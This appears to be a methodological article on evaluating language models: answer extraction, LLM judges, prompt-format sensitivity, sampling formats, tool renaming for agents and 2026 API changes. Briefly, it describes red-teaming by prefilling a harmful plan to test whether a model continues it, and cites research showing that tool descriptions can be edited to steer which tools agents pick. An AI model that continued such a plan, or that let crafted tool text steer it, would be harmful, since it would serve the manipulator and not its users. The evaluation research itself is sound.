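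SecEval tells models to "select the correct answers", but according to Berriche and colleagues some of its questions are worded as if only one answer is correct. On the 927 questions with several correct options, eight models gave a single letter between 10% and 33% of the time. The scorer gives no credit for an incomplete set. This case is less clear than the placeholder case. The audit's printed example asks for "controls" in the plural, which fits the instruction, and Gemma-4 may have missed one of the two correct answers. Berriche and colleagues did not test a new wording on its own. They also note that a harness can't determine from the published files whether a benchmark is meant to award partial credit.

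On SECURE, an 8-billion-parameter model called Primus-Merged often repeated the options before answering. An extractor that takes the first letter records such a reply as "A", whatever answer follows. On one SECURE task, Primus-Merged gave an explanation or repeated the options on 950 of 1,072 questions. The 48-point figure compares it with the median of the other models, so it includes any real difference in ability. The failure is real, but its size also depends on the extractor that Berriche and colleagues had to reconstruct because SECURE's creators released none.

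A scorer can mistake an error message for an answer. SecEval limits replies to five tokens, but the API the auditors used for GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The harness saved the error messages as replies, searched them for letters and scored GPT-5.4 at 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

Berriche and colleagues measured the effect of the scorer separately from the effect of prompts and settings. They first applied one fixed extraction rule to replies from the original and standardised set-ups, then kept the standardised replies and replaced the rule with a judge. On five of the eight benchmarks, changing the prompts and settings reordered the models more than changing the scorer did. On AthenaBench, for example, the rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.34 when the prompts and settings changed and 0.99 when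 the scorer changed, so an evaluator who only switched to a judge would miss most of the problem there.

### The Format Sensitivity Index

Some tests ask for an answer in a strict schema, such as a JSON object with a single field. A model can then fail because it doesn't know the answer or because it breaks the schema. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, proposes two measures that help to distinguish these cases. For model m on task t, let A be the accuracy under format f, and let P be parseability, the share of replies in which the scorer can find an answer:

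FSI(m, t) = max over f of A(m, t, f) − min over f of A(m, t, f)

PSI(m, t) = max over f of P(m, t, f) − min over f of P(m, t, f)

The Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across formats, and the Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the same gap in the share of replies that are readable. Mehta tested four models on seven question-answering tasks with five formats: plain answers, JSON, labelled fields, labelled fields between markers, and reasoning followed by an answer. Each task had 200 questions, and Mehta ran each question five times per model and format, for a total of 140,000 replies.

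| Model | Mean FSI | Mean PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Phi-4's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points on average between its best and worst formats. Under the JSON format, 85.3% of its replies began with code fences (```), although the prompt forbade them. The scorer could parse only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. A parser that removed the fences would probably have recovered many answers. Qwen-2.5-72B followed all five formats, and its accuracy barely changed between them.

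Across all combinations of model, task and format, accuracy and parseability had a correlation of 0.825. Mehta also fitted a regression that allows for differences between models, tasks and formats. In it, a ten-point fall in parseability goes with a fall of about eight points in accuracy. Part of this relationship is built in, because the scorer counts unreadable replies as wrong:

accuracy = parseability × accuracy on readable replies

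Phi-4's figures under JSON imply about 25% accuracy on the replies the scorer could read (0.7 divided by 2.8). This isn't a fair estimate of its ability, since those replies were a small and unusual group. The two indices show when a low score comes with a failure to follow the schema, but not what the model would have scored if it had followed the schema.

The set-up may also exaggerate the failures. Mehta allowed 24 tokens per reply, which leaves little room in the reasoning-first format, so some unreadable replies may have been cut off. FSI is also the gap between the highest and lowest of five noisy scores, so it is above zero even for a model unaffected by format. Qwen's 0.024 may be little more than noise, but Phi-4's 0.763 is too large to be mostly noise.

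Whether a scorer should deduct points for a broken schema depends on what the evaluation claims to measure. If another program has to read the model's output, following the schema is part of the task. In a test of school science, the schema is incidental, and a strict parser makes the score depend on formatting as well as knowledge.

### Counting unread replies separately

The simplest defence is to record each reply as correct, wrong or unread, rather than only correct or wrong. Suppose a model answers n questions, the scorer can read v of the replies, and c of those are correct. Some benchmarks report c/v and others c/n. On one CTI-Bench task, the scorer could read two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both were correct. The score was 100% by the first formula and 0.2% by the second. Neither score is usable, but reporting two correct, none wrong and 998 unread would have made the scoring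 fault obvious. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% in the standardised harness.

The evaluator should then look at a sample of the replies the scorer couldn't parse. If they contain answers, a better scorer can regrade them without another call to the model. If they are empty, cut off or full of copied instructions, the evaluator has to fix the prompt or settings and run the test again. Failed requests and refusals that the API signals each need their own category. To make these checks possible, the harness has to save every raw reply with the prompt and settings that produced it.

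Counting the replies from which the extractor could not read an answer misses cases where it picked the wrong letter. When Primus-Merged repeated the options, the harness recorded its reply as a valid but wrong answer.

### Two scorers on the same replies

Running a second scorer over the saved replies can catch such errors. RedSage-Bench has three scoring rules. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under the rule that requires the whole reply to match the answer and 80.0% under the rule that checks only how the reply begins. The replies were the same, so the entire difference came from the scoring. An evaluator who ran only the strict rule would have had no reason to suspect the scorer.

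The two scorers should work differently, since two similar patterns are likely to miss the same answers. Berriche and colleagues compared a judge, GPT-5.4, with a fixed extraction rule. On multiple-choice questions, the two disagreed on 50,456 replies, about one in eight. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 98.1% of these, which suggests that the rule was usually wrong. Reading a few dozen of the disputed replies from each model would show what kind of mistake the rule was making, as there are too many to reread them all.

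For multiple-choice and true/false questions, Liu and colleagues use a rule to extract the answer, and three judges vote only if the rule finds no clear answer or several that conflict. This avoids most of the judge calls, but the judges never see replies where the rule extracts a clear answer that isn't the one the model gave. To catch these errors, an evaluator would still need to run the judges on a sample of the replies that the rule accepted.

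Agreement between two scorers doesn't prove that a score is sound. Both would have correctly marked Foundation-Sec's empty replies on CyberMetric as wrong.

### Checking the judge

Evaluators also have to check the judge against people. Raw agreement can mislead here. Suppose 90% of a model's replies are correct and a careless judge accepts everything. The judge agrees with the human graders 90% of the time without having detected a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

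κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side marks answers correct. For the careless judge both are 0.9, so κ is zero. Hua and colleagues report a κ of 0.98 between their judge and the human majority on ARC-Challenge, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The human graders also often disagreed with one another on NarrativeQA, so the lower κ is partly due to questions whose answers are open to interpretation.

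The choice of replies to check matters as much as the statistic, because a random sample estimates the overall error rate while a sample of difficult replies shows where the errors are. Berriche and colleagues first drew 80 replies at random from across the benchmarks, and human graders agreed with the judge on all of them. A sample of that size could easily miss an error rate of two or three per cent. They then drew 120 difficult replies, half where the judge had found no answer and half where it disagreed with the extraction rule. The judge was right on 113 of these, but it credited some answers the model never committed to and missed others amid stray text.

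A judge's errors can also change the gap between models. If it accepts 98% of correct replies and 10% of wrong ones, a model that is really right 60% of the time scores 62.8%, and one that is right 20% of the time scores 27.6%. The weaker model gains more because it gives more wrong replies. An evaluator who knows both rates can work backwards:

true accuracy = (observed score − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

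*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a fuller method that includes these rates in the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of reply. A single correction would favour one model over another if their styles caused the judge to make errors at different rates.

### The judge has an interface too

Using a judge adds another model to the harness, with its own prompt, settings and provider. The audit needed 486,620 judge calls for a single round of grading. On one true/false task, the judge's instructions described the wrong answer format, which is the kind of fault the audit was meant to find. Berriche and colleagues corrected the mismatch before they computed the scores.

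The examples in a judge's prompt can influence its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that a judge becomes too lenient when its examples are overwhelmingly accepted answers, but that an equal skew towards rejected answers does not make it stricter. Evaluators who know about this problem can easily fix it by balancing the examples.

Judges can also be consistent but biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models, mostly on deciding which of two replies is better. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again but clearly favoured replies in one position. Swapping the two replies revealed this bias, which repeating the judgment would not have done. A judge that compares one reply with a known answer has an easier job and can't have this kind of position bias, so these results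 are weak evidence about the judges that Hua and colleagues and the auditors used. They are more relevant to tests without an answer key.

A judge may also grade its own replies or those of a related model. This did little harm in the two studies that tested it. When Hua and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade its own answers on ARC-Challenge, its average score was slightly lower than when GPT-4o-mini graded them, though its scores varied more between templates. In the audit, GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 points higher when it graded itself than when Sonnet 4.6 did. Both studies gave the judge the correct answer, which makes bias toward its own replies less likely.

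Evaluators who reach the judge through a provider's API also depend on that provider to keep it unchanged. Berriche and colleagues recommend keeping the judge's model, prompt and settings constant and saving the raw replies. If the provider announces that it will retire the judge, evaluators can grade the saved replies with the old and new judges while both are available, and measure how much the scores change.

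## Choosing prompt formats at random

A good scorer removes some of the differences between formats, but a model's answers to hard questions can still change with the presentation. A score obtained under one format therefore depends partly on which format the evaluator picked. Since 2023, several research groups have proposed that evaluators instead define a population of acceptable formats, draw some at random, and estimate how the model scores across the whole population.

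The table gives invented scores for two models under five formats.

| Format | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% |
| 2 | 68% | 72% |
| 3 | 70% | 74% |
| 4 | 71% | 71% |
| 5 | 79% | 73% |
| Average | 70.0% | 72.6% |

An evaluator who picked format 5 would report a six-point lead for A, and one who picked format 1 would report an eleven-point lead for B. Across all five formats, B has the higher average and its scores vary much less, while A has the highest single score.

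Stating the population of formats lets other people draw new ones from it. For example, "four label styles, six separators and all 24 orders of the options" defines 576 formats. The evaluator can also calculate how far the sample average is likely to be from the average over all 576, but only if the formats were drawn at random rather than chosen by taste.

### Searching for the best and worst formats

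In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) defined a population of prompt formats with a grammar, a set of rules for building templates. The basic unit is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields together or number the items of a list with letters or Roman numerals. Two formats are equivalent if they follow the same rules and use the same descriptors, so they can differ only in separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering. The grammar never replaces a word with a synonym, so nobody has to judge whether a paraphrase kept its meaning. Extra restrictions exclude odd combinations, such as a line break after each descriptor when the fields share a line.

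The measure is the spread, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy over a set of formats, as in Mehta's later Format Sensitivity Index. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model calls for one task. FormatSpread, the group's search program, needs fewer because it uses Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options whose payoffs are unknown. For each format, it keeps a Beta distribution, which describes what the format's accuracy might be given its results so far. With no other information, 16 correct answers out of 20 give a distribution with a mean of about 77%, and 8 out of 20 give one with a mean of about 41%. In each round, the program draws a random value from every format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions and updates that format's distribution. It soon stops picking weak formats, but it still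 occasionally tests a format with few results because that format's distribution is wide. After using half its budget of model calls, the program searches for the lowest accuracy instead, keeping its earlier results.

With 51,200 calls over 320 formats, this search estimated the spread to within one point of its true value, compared with four points when the calls were divided evenly, at 160 questions per format.

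The spreads measured in 2023 had a median of 7.5 points with ten formats per task, and exceeded 70 points on several tasks. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 320 formats and a maximum of 56. On one task about stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Answers were scored either by likelihood or by a strict match with the start of the reply, and the scoring method probably accounts for part of these figures.

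Those models are long out of date, but the experiments also showed why looking for one good format is a poor strategy. Sclar and colleagues built chains of three formats, changing one feature at each step. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about a third of the chains, as it would if the formats were ordered at random, so an evaluator can't find the best template by improving it step by step. A format that suited one model also often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under another with probability 0.14. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports a similar result for five cognitive tests with 30 prompt variations, where Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B reversed leads of ten points or more with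 probability 0.16.

The spread is an awkward summary because it can grow but never shrink as the evaluator tries more formats. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least five points on about 17% of their tasks. A spread over 10 formats therefore can't be compared with one over 320. The spread also depends only on the best- and worst-scoring formats, however unusual they are.

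### Which summary suits which user

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the summary should depend on who will use it. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the paraphrases by hand, and kept about 240 per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. For a model's accuracies over a set of paraphrases, they define four measures:

MaxP = the highest accuracy

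AvgP = the average accuracy

Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP)

CPS = Sat × MaxP

MaxP suits a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product and can search for the best one. AvgP suits a company introducing a new model, since its customers will phrase their prompts in many ways. The combined performance score (CPS) suits someone choosing a model for a platform with many different uses, where both peak performance and consistency matter. In the invented table, A scores higher on MaxP, by 79% to 74%, while B scores higher on AvgP and on CPS, the latter by 0.730 to 0.719.

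The choice between maximum and average performance can change the verdict on a model. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place by MaxP with 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%. A developer with time to search for a good prompt would have been content with either model, while most other users would have found both of little use.

CPS is the least convincing of the measures because it can fall when a model's best score rises and its average stays the same. If the average is 70%, CPS is 0.723 when the best score is 85%, and 0.713 when the best score is 95%. Anyone who cares about both best and average performance can report MaxP and AvgP side by side.

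MaxP tends to overstate a model's accuracy because it takes the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time under each of 200 templates, and the evaluator tests each template on its own sample of 100 questions. The best template will score around 82% by luck alone. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to retest the best prompt on new questions, which removes this bias.

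In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instructions scored higher than the estimated average across the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. Benchmark writers may well keep rewording their instructions until the models available at the time can follow them, so a single published template is not a random draw.

### Estimating the whole distribution

An average and a maximum leave out much of the distribution. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate all of it. Let Y be 1 if the model answers question j correctly under format i, and 0 otherwise. With J questions, the score under format i is

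S(i) = (1/J) × Σⱼ Y(i, j)

The quantile Q(p) is the lowest score such that at least a share p of the formats score at or below it. Q(0.5), the median, describes typical use. Q(0.95) can be read as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and Q(0.05) as what a user who knows nothing about prompting might get. Unlike the spread, these quantiles do not keep growing with the number of formats.

For MMLU, with 100 formats and about 14,000 questions, a complete table would need 1.4 million answers per model. The group's method, PromptEval, collects a small part of the table and predicts the rest. In its simplest version, each format has a parameter θ for how much it helps the model, and each question has a difficulty β:

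P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with formats in place of pupils. A format with θ = 1 gives the model an 88% chance of answering an easy question (β = −1) correctly and a 27% chance on a hard one (β = 2). With θ = 0.5, the chances are 82% and 18%. A wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right is therefore stronger evidence against the format than a wrong answer to a hard question.

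The procedure first divides the available calls roughly evenly across formats and across questions. It then fits the parameters by logistic regression. It estimates each format's score by combining the observed answers with the predicted chances of a correct answer on the questions not tested in that format. Finally, it computes the quantiles from the estimated scores of all the formats.

PromptEval's smallest budget is 200 calls across 100 formats, while an average MMLU subject has about 250 questions. Each format gets only two answers, so a plain average could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval therefore relies heavily on results from other formats to estimate each format's score. Its better versions also use features of the formats, such as whether they contain a colon or a dash, so that results from one format help estimate the scores of others with the same feature. Polo and colleagues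 report accurate medians from 200 calls, but the extreme quantiles need more. Good estimates of the whole distribution across the 100 formats took two to four times as many calls as an ordinary single-prompt run.

The simple model assumes that a helpful format helps on every question, apart from the effect of difficulty. If one format fails only on questions with long options, the predictions for it will be wrong. The assumption did no great harm on the three benchmarks where Polo and colleagues compared the method's estimates with complete tables, but an evaluator with a new benchmark has no complete table to check against.

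Their data for 15 open models also show that format effects can cancel out across subjects. Over all of MMLU, the spreads were small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. But within single subjects, the average spread was around ten points for most models. A claim about a model's knowledge of virology therefore requires more care about format effects than a claim about its total score.

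### How many formats are enough

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many rewordings of a prompt are needed for a meaningful result. It uses the method of moments, which works from quantities such as the mean and variance of the scores across rewordings that preserve meaning. The paper found substantial sensitivity to rewording even in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time.

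A standard calculation shows what the number depends on. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between formats with a standard deviation s of 4 points, its average accuracy p is 70%, and the benchmark has N = 1,000 questions. The evaluator draws K formats, divides the questions among them at random, and puts each question to the model once. The standard error of the overall score is then approximately

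SE = √(s²/K + p(1 − p)/N)

| Formats (K) | Model calls | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2.47 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 1.76 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.45 |

With 16 formats, each one gets 62 or 63 questions, and the run takes no more calls than it would with one format. The evaluator only has to write the templates and make sure the scorer can read all of the replies. Adding questions hardly helps if the format stays the same, since even ten thousand questions under one format leave a standard error of 4.03 points.

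Most benchmark reports either give no error bar or count only the second term, which here is 1.45 points, about a third of the real uncertainty with one format. The omission is worse when the evaluator compares two models. If their format effects are unrelated, using a single format adds an error of 5.7 points to the measured gap between them, even when both models get the same format. Using 16 formats reduces that error to 1.4 points.

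Solving the formula for K gives the number of formats needed for a target error. Nine formats bring the standard error down to 2 points, but reaching 1.5 points takes 107 because the questions alone contribute 1.45 points. Reducing the error below 1.45 points requires more questions.

The evaluator needs to know s for this calculation, but splitting the questions among the formats gives a poor estimate of it. Each of the 16 formats is scored on about 62 questions, with a standard error of 5.8 points, so chance differences between the formats are larger than the real ones. A pilot run in which the model answers the same few hundred questions under every format gives a much better estimate. At the other extreme, the evaluator can draw a new format for each question, as Mizrahi and colleagues did for the OpenAI models. This gives the most precise average but no score for any single format.

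The formula assumes that the evaluator randomly drew the formats from the population and randomly assigned the questions to them. It also leaves out any interaction between question and format, such as digit labels that confuse a model only on arithmetic. Hua and colleagues found such interactions in Gemma-2's answers. With random assignment, interactions do not bias the average, and they barely affect the standard error because p(1 − p) already covers all the variation in a single right-or-wrong answer. They are more of a problem for PromptEval, which has to predict answers that the model never gave.

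### Format effects in newer models

A standard deviation of 4 points is high for recent models. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) tested nine open models from 2024, with 7 to 405 billion parameters, under ten ordinary prompts. After they excluded one prompt, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across the remaining nine ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, although their abstract gives a maximum of 10. The gap ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 points on AGIEval, a set of exam questions, and from 2 to 7.9 points on mathematics problems. The highest and lowest of nine random values are about three standard deviations apart on average, so the MMLU-Pro gaps suggest standard deviations between 0.4 and 5 points.

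*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model from NVIDIA, gives the standard deviation of scores across prompts. The developers varied the wording, the level of detail, the problem's position in the prompt and the answer format, and averaged eight runs for each prompt.

| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
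| Competition mathematics | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.14 |

All three are fairly small models that reason before they answer, and the figures come from the developer of the model that does well in them. Still, the spreads are far below those of 2023. If s is 1 point, the standard error on 1,000 questions at 70% accuracy falls only from 1.76 points with one format to 1.47 with 16. If s is 1.9, it falls from 2.39 to 1.53. At these spreads, choosing formats at random is an easy precaution rather than a large correction. It also guards against the rare format that breaks a model altogether.

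Nalbandyan and colleagues also report a consistency rate. For each question, they compute the share of all pairs of answers that agree, then average it over the questions. Ten prompts give 45 pairs per question. If a model answers "B" under eight prompts and "C" under the other two, 29 pairs agree, so its consistency on that question is 64%. Two versions of Llama 70B had nearly equal consistency on MMLU-Pro (72% and 70.8%), although the newer one was 6.6 points more accurate.

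Some of this inconsistency comes from random sampling rather than format. When only the random seed changed, at a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-405B had a consistency of 83.3% on MMLU-Pro, the highest among the larger models. An evaluator who samples at such a temperature has to repeat some runs with the same format to avoid mistaking randomness for sensitivity to format. The eight runs per prompt in the Nemotron report serve this purpose.

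### Format as a part of the variance

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a more general account of where uncertainty in scores comes from. It says a score can estimate either benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on exactly the questions in the benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The term p(1 − p)/N applies to generalized accuracy because it treats the 1,000 questions as a sample from a larger set. It overstates the error in benchmark accuracy, since the questions there are fixed.

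Keller and colleagues analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, which resemble the regression in PromptEval but treat question difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. This method divides the variance of the results into a between-question part (some questions are harder than others) and a within-question part (the model answers the same question differently on different runs). *New Report*, NIST's summary, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%, one involving small tables about penguins and the other asking whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered individual penguin questions more consistently across runs, but their performance varied more between penguin questions than between logic questions.

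Format is not one of the components in NIST's description, but the same kind of model has room for it:

log-odds of a correct answer = average + question + format + (question × format)

Leaving out the last two terms mixes the effect of format into the other estimates. If every run uses the same format, the effect shifts the average, and repeating the questions ten times makes the shifted average look more certain. If the format changes between runs and nobody records it, the effect counts as within-question inconsistency, and the model looks more erratic than it is. Separating these effects requires a design in which formats and questions overlap, and a record of the format used for each answer.

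### Renaming an agent's tools

Agent evaluations depend on more text than multiple-choice tests do. The harness sends the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that gives the names and types of the tool's inputs. The model chooses among the tools based on that text alone. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that some edits to a tool's description drastically increased how often models used it. If an evaluator's tool descriptions happen to suit one model, that model's score can rise for reasons that have little to do with its skill at the task.

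Evaluators can choose tool names and descriptions at random, just as they can prompt formats. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is an Apple benchmark in which models hold a conversation and use tools that change a stored state. It includes versions with scrambled tool names and descriptions. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on tool use, also tests format sensitivity.

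Scrambling and rewording test different things. Suppose an AI travel agent has a tool called "search_flights" with inputs "origin" and "date". Renaming it "find_flights", with inputs "from" and "day", keeps all the information, so a change in the score shows sensitivity to an incidental feature. Renaming it "tool_7" removes information. A careful model can still use the tool if the description explains what it does, but the task is harder, so a lower score is partly fair. If the description is scrambled too, the model may fail only because it couldn't guess what the tool does. An evaluator who wants to measure the effects of incidental features should use rewording and report any results from scrambled versions separately.

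The harness has to keep a table of old and new names, translate each call before it reaches the real tool, and translate the tool's output before it reaches the model. If it doesn't translate the output, a model that calls "find_flights" may receive an error about a missing "origin" in "search_flights", and the test then measures how well the model copes with a faulty harness.

Agent runs are expensive, so the number of runs per variant matters. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) takes software-repair tasks from two benchmarks, draws 20 equivalent variants of each, and runs the agent once on each variant. Since agents behave differently from run to run, one might expect fewer variants with several runs each to be safer. The paper proves the opposite for a fixed budget. Let B be the total number of runs, R the runs per variant, σ²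 the variance of the success rate between variants, and w the average variance of a single run within a variant. The variance of the estimated average is

σ² × R/B + w/B

The second part depends only on the budget, and the first is smallest when each variant is run once (R = 1). Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on average, and its success rate differs between variants with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is 11.2 points for twenty variants with one run each, 13.6 for five variants with four runs each, and 22.5 for 20 runs of a single variant. However, one run per variant is not enough to identify which variants lower the success rate, because a single failure may be chance.

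### Who chooses the population

An evaluator who samples prompt formats at random still has to choose the population to sample from, and a model can look steady or fragile depending on which kinds of change that population contains. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) measured how much the probability of a reply changes when another prompt with the same intent replaces the original. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, new templates had an average effect of 1.05 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.13 for paraphrases. On open-ended instructions, paraphrases had the larger effect, at 0.41 compared with 0.15 for templates.

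Requiring prompt formats to preserve meaning does not settle which ones belong in the population. *Brittlebench* (2026) accepts any change that keeps the correct answer the same and removes no information needed to find it. It includes typos and padding, and adding more of them made performance worse. A population with many typos measures how well a model handles messy input. That is useful to know about a product, but it is a separate question from whether a score depends on the harness author's choice of separators.

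Some formats in a population will also be unnatural or defective. Nalbandyan and colleagues excluded a prompt that told models to reply with only a single letter and then to conclude with a full sentence. Every model's accuracy dropped sharply on that prompt. Excluding it was reasonable because the instructions conflict, but they made the decision after seeing the results. An evaluator with an interest in the outcome could drop an inconvenient format in the same way. Writing the exclusion rule before the run avoids this problem.

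A few bad formats may have little effect on how models compare. Of the automatic paraphrases that Mizrahi and colleagues checked, 10% were wrong for one benchmark and about 16% for the other, yet removing them left the ranking of the models almost unchanged on all tasks but one. This evidence covers only rankings. Defective prompts would still lower the average score, so an evaluator who needs an absolute figure should remove them.

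Polo and colleagues leave open the question of which prompts to use. It probably has no general answer, because the right population of prompts depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Evaluators can still publish the rules that generate the formats, the random seed, and the result for each kind of change. A reader who thinks typos don't belong can then leave those results out.

### Average formats and skilled users

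An average over formats understates what a skilled user can get from a model. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. Somebody who wants help with a cyberattack will try many prompts and keep the one that works, so a low average doesn't make a model safe if it succeeds under one format in twenty. Such tests need elicitation, which means setting up the test to bring out the model's best performance.

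Scores from sampled formats can fall far short of what a model can do. Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, tested prompts in which each worked example has a different format and the model must also rewrite the example in another format. On one task, Llama-3-70B scored between 14% and 23% with ten ordinary prompts, and between 71% and 80% with ten mixed-format prompts. No amount of sampling from the ordinary prompts would have revealed that ability, and neither would the spread in scores, which was about nine points in both cases. The gain may come from the rewriting as much as from the variety of formats, and the mixed-format prompts did worse on a few combinations of model and task.

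To support a claim about peak ability, the evaluator can search for each model's best format on half of the questions and report the score on the other half. The evaluator could instead use the upper quantiles from PromptEval, but PromptEval estimates these least well, and they cover only the formats in the population. A random sample is still useful because it shows how hard it would be for a user to find a format that works well. A model that reaches 80% under nearly every format poses a different risk from one that does so under only one format in a hundred.

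Sclar and colleagues similarly concede that a developer who builds a product on one prompt can choose a format that works and ignore the rest. They recommend reporting a range of scores across formats mainly for comparisons between models and for claims about general abilities.

### Formats that developers have trained on

Developers can tune a model to a public list of 16 formats, as people did with the separators on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Instructions can also leak into training data by accident, so Mizrahi and colleagues repeated part of their study with instructions that people wrote after the models were trained. They found similar inconsistencies.

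Drawing new formats for each round of testing makes it less useful for developers to train a model on a list of old ones. The evaluator can publish the grammar in advance and the seed only after the run. New formats make scores from different rounds harder to compare, because each score has its own format error. With s at 4 points and 16 formats, that adds 1.4 points of error to the change from one year to the next. Keeping some old formats alongside the new ones makes the comparison easier and helps detect training on the list. If a model scores 80% on last year's published formats and 72% on new ones from the same grammar, and chance can't explain the gap, its developers have probably trained on the list.

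Developers could also train on formats from the whole grammar. This would do little harm to the test, because a model that answers equally well with letters or digits, and with or without colons, has lost a weakness that the evaluator did not want to measure. The multi-format training by Liu and colleagues had roughly this effect on GLM4-9B. But a low spread would then show robustness only to the kinds of variation in the grammar, and the model might still be sensitive to other formats that users write.

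## How API changes in 2026 affected existing tests

Evaluators control the wording of their prompts, but the provider decides which requests its API accepts and what it sends back. Anthropic changed both several times in 2026, mostly when it released new models. An evaluator who updated only the model's name in an old test could get an error, or a normal-looking score even though the test was no longer the same.

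### The end of prefill

Prefill means ending a request with the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. If the reply to the question about atmospheric gases starts with "The answer is (", the next token is almost certain to be a letter, which makes scoring easy. Safety researchers also use prefill to put a model in a position it would rarely reach by itself. In one kind of test, they write the first steps of a harmful plan as if the model had taken them, then check whether it continues.

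According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6 launched on 5 February 2026 without support for prefill. Prefilled requests to that model or later Opus models fail with an HTTP 400 error. In its migration guide for Opus 5, Anthropic instead recommends system prompt instructions or structured outputs, which make the reply follow a schema. Either can put a letter where the scorer expects it, but they can't make it look as if the model has already started on a harmful plan, so safety tests that rely on this have no direct substitute for prefill.

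The change also broke programs that used prefill unintentionally. Agent software sometimes sends a conversation that ends with the model's own message, and the API treats that message as a prefill. In *Bug*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity reports that Claude models worked for several turns and then failed, and suspects this was the cause. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) announces a fix to its agent framework, which now adds a user message whenever a conversation would end with the model's. This keeps the agent running, but the model receives a message that the evaluator didn't write and may not know about.

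Opus 4.7, released in April, returns an error if a request sets any of the sampling settings temperature, top_p or top_k to anything but the default. Some evaluators had set temperature to 0 to get repeatable answers, although Anthropic points out that this never guaranteed identical outputs. Two other changes cause no error. The API used to return a summary of the model's reasoning by default, but now leaves that text empty unless the request asks for it. A new tokenizer also splits the same text into up to 35% more tokens, so a 1,000-token limit may hold only as much text as 740 tokens did before.

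### Opus 5.5 changes that return errors

The table groups the main differences between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Anthropic calls the reasoning a model does before and between its visible outputs "thinking", and the API returns it in separate thinking blocks.

| Change in Opus 5.5 | Result for an old request | What a test can lose |
|---|---|---|
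| Thinking is always on | Error if the request turns it off | A baseline without reasoning |
| No forced tool use | Error if the request requires a tool call | An answer in a fixed place every time |
| Thinking tied to an unedited conversation | Error on some accounts | Transcripts with edited history |
| Older computer-use tool dropped | Error, except on Amazon Bedrock | Code that lets the model operate a screen |
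| Thinking tied to certain models | Success, but the API drops unreadable blocks | Reasoning from earlier turns |
| Text between tool calls moves into thinking blocks | Success, but the text is empty by default | The agent's running commentary |
| Default effort falls from high to medium | Success with the lower setting | Comparability with Opus 5 |
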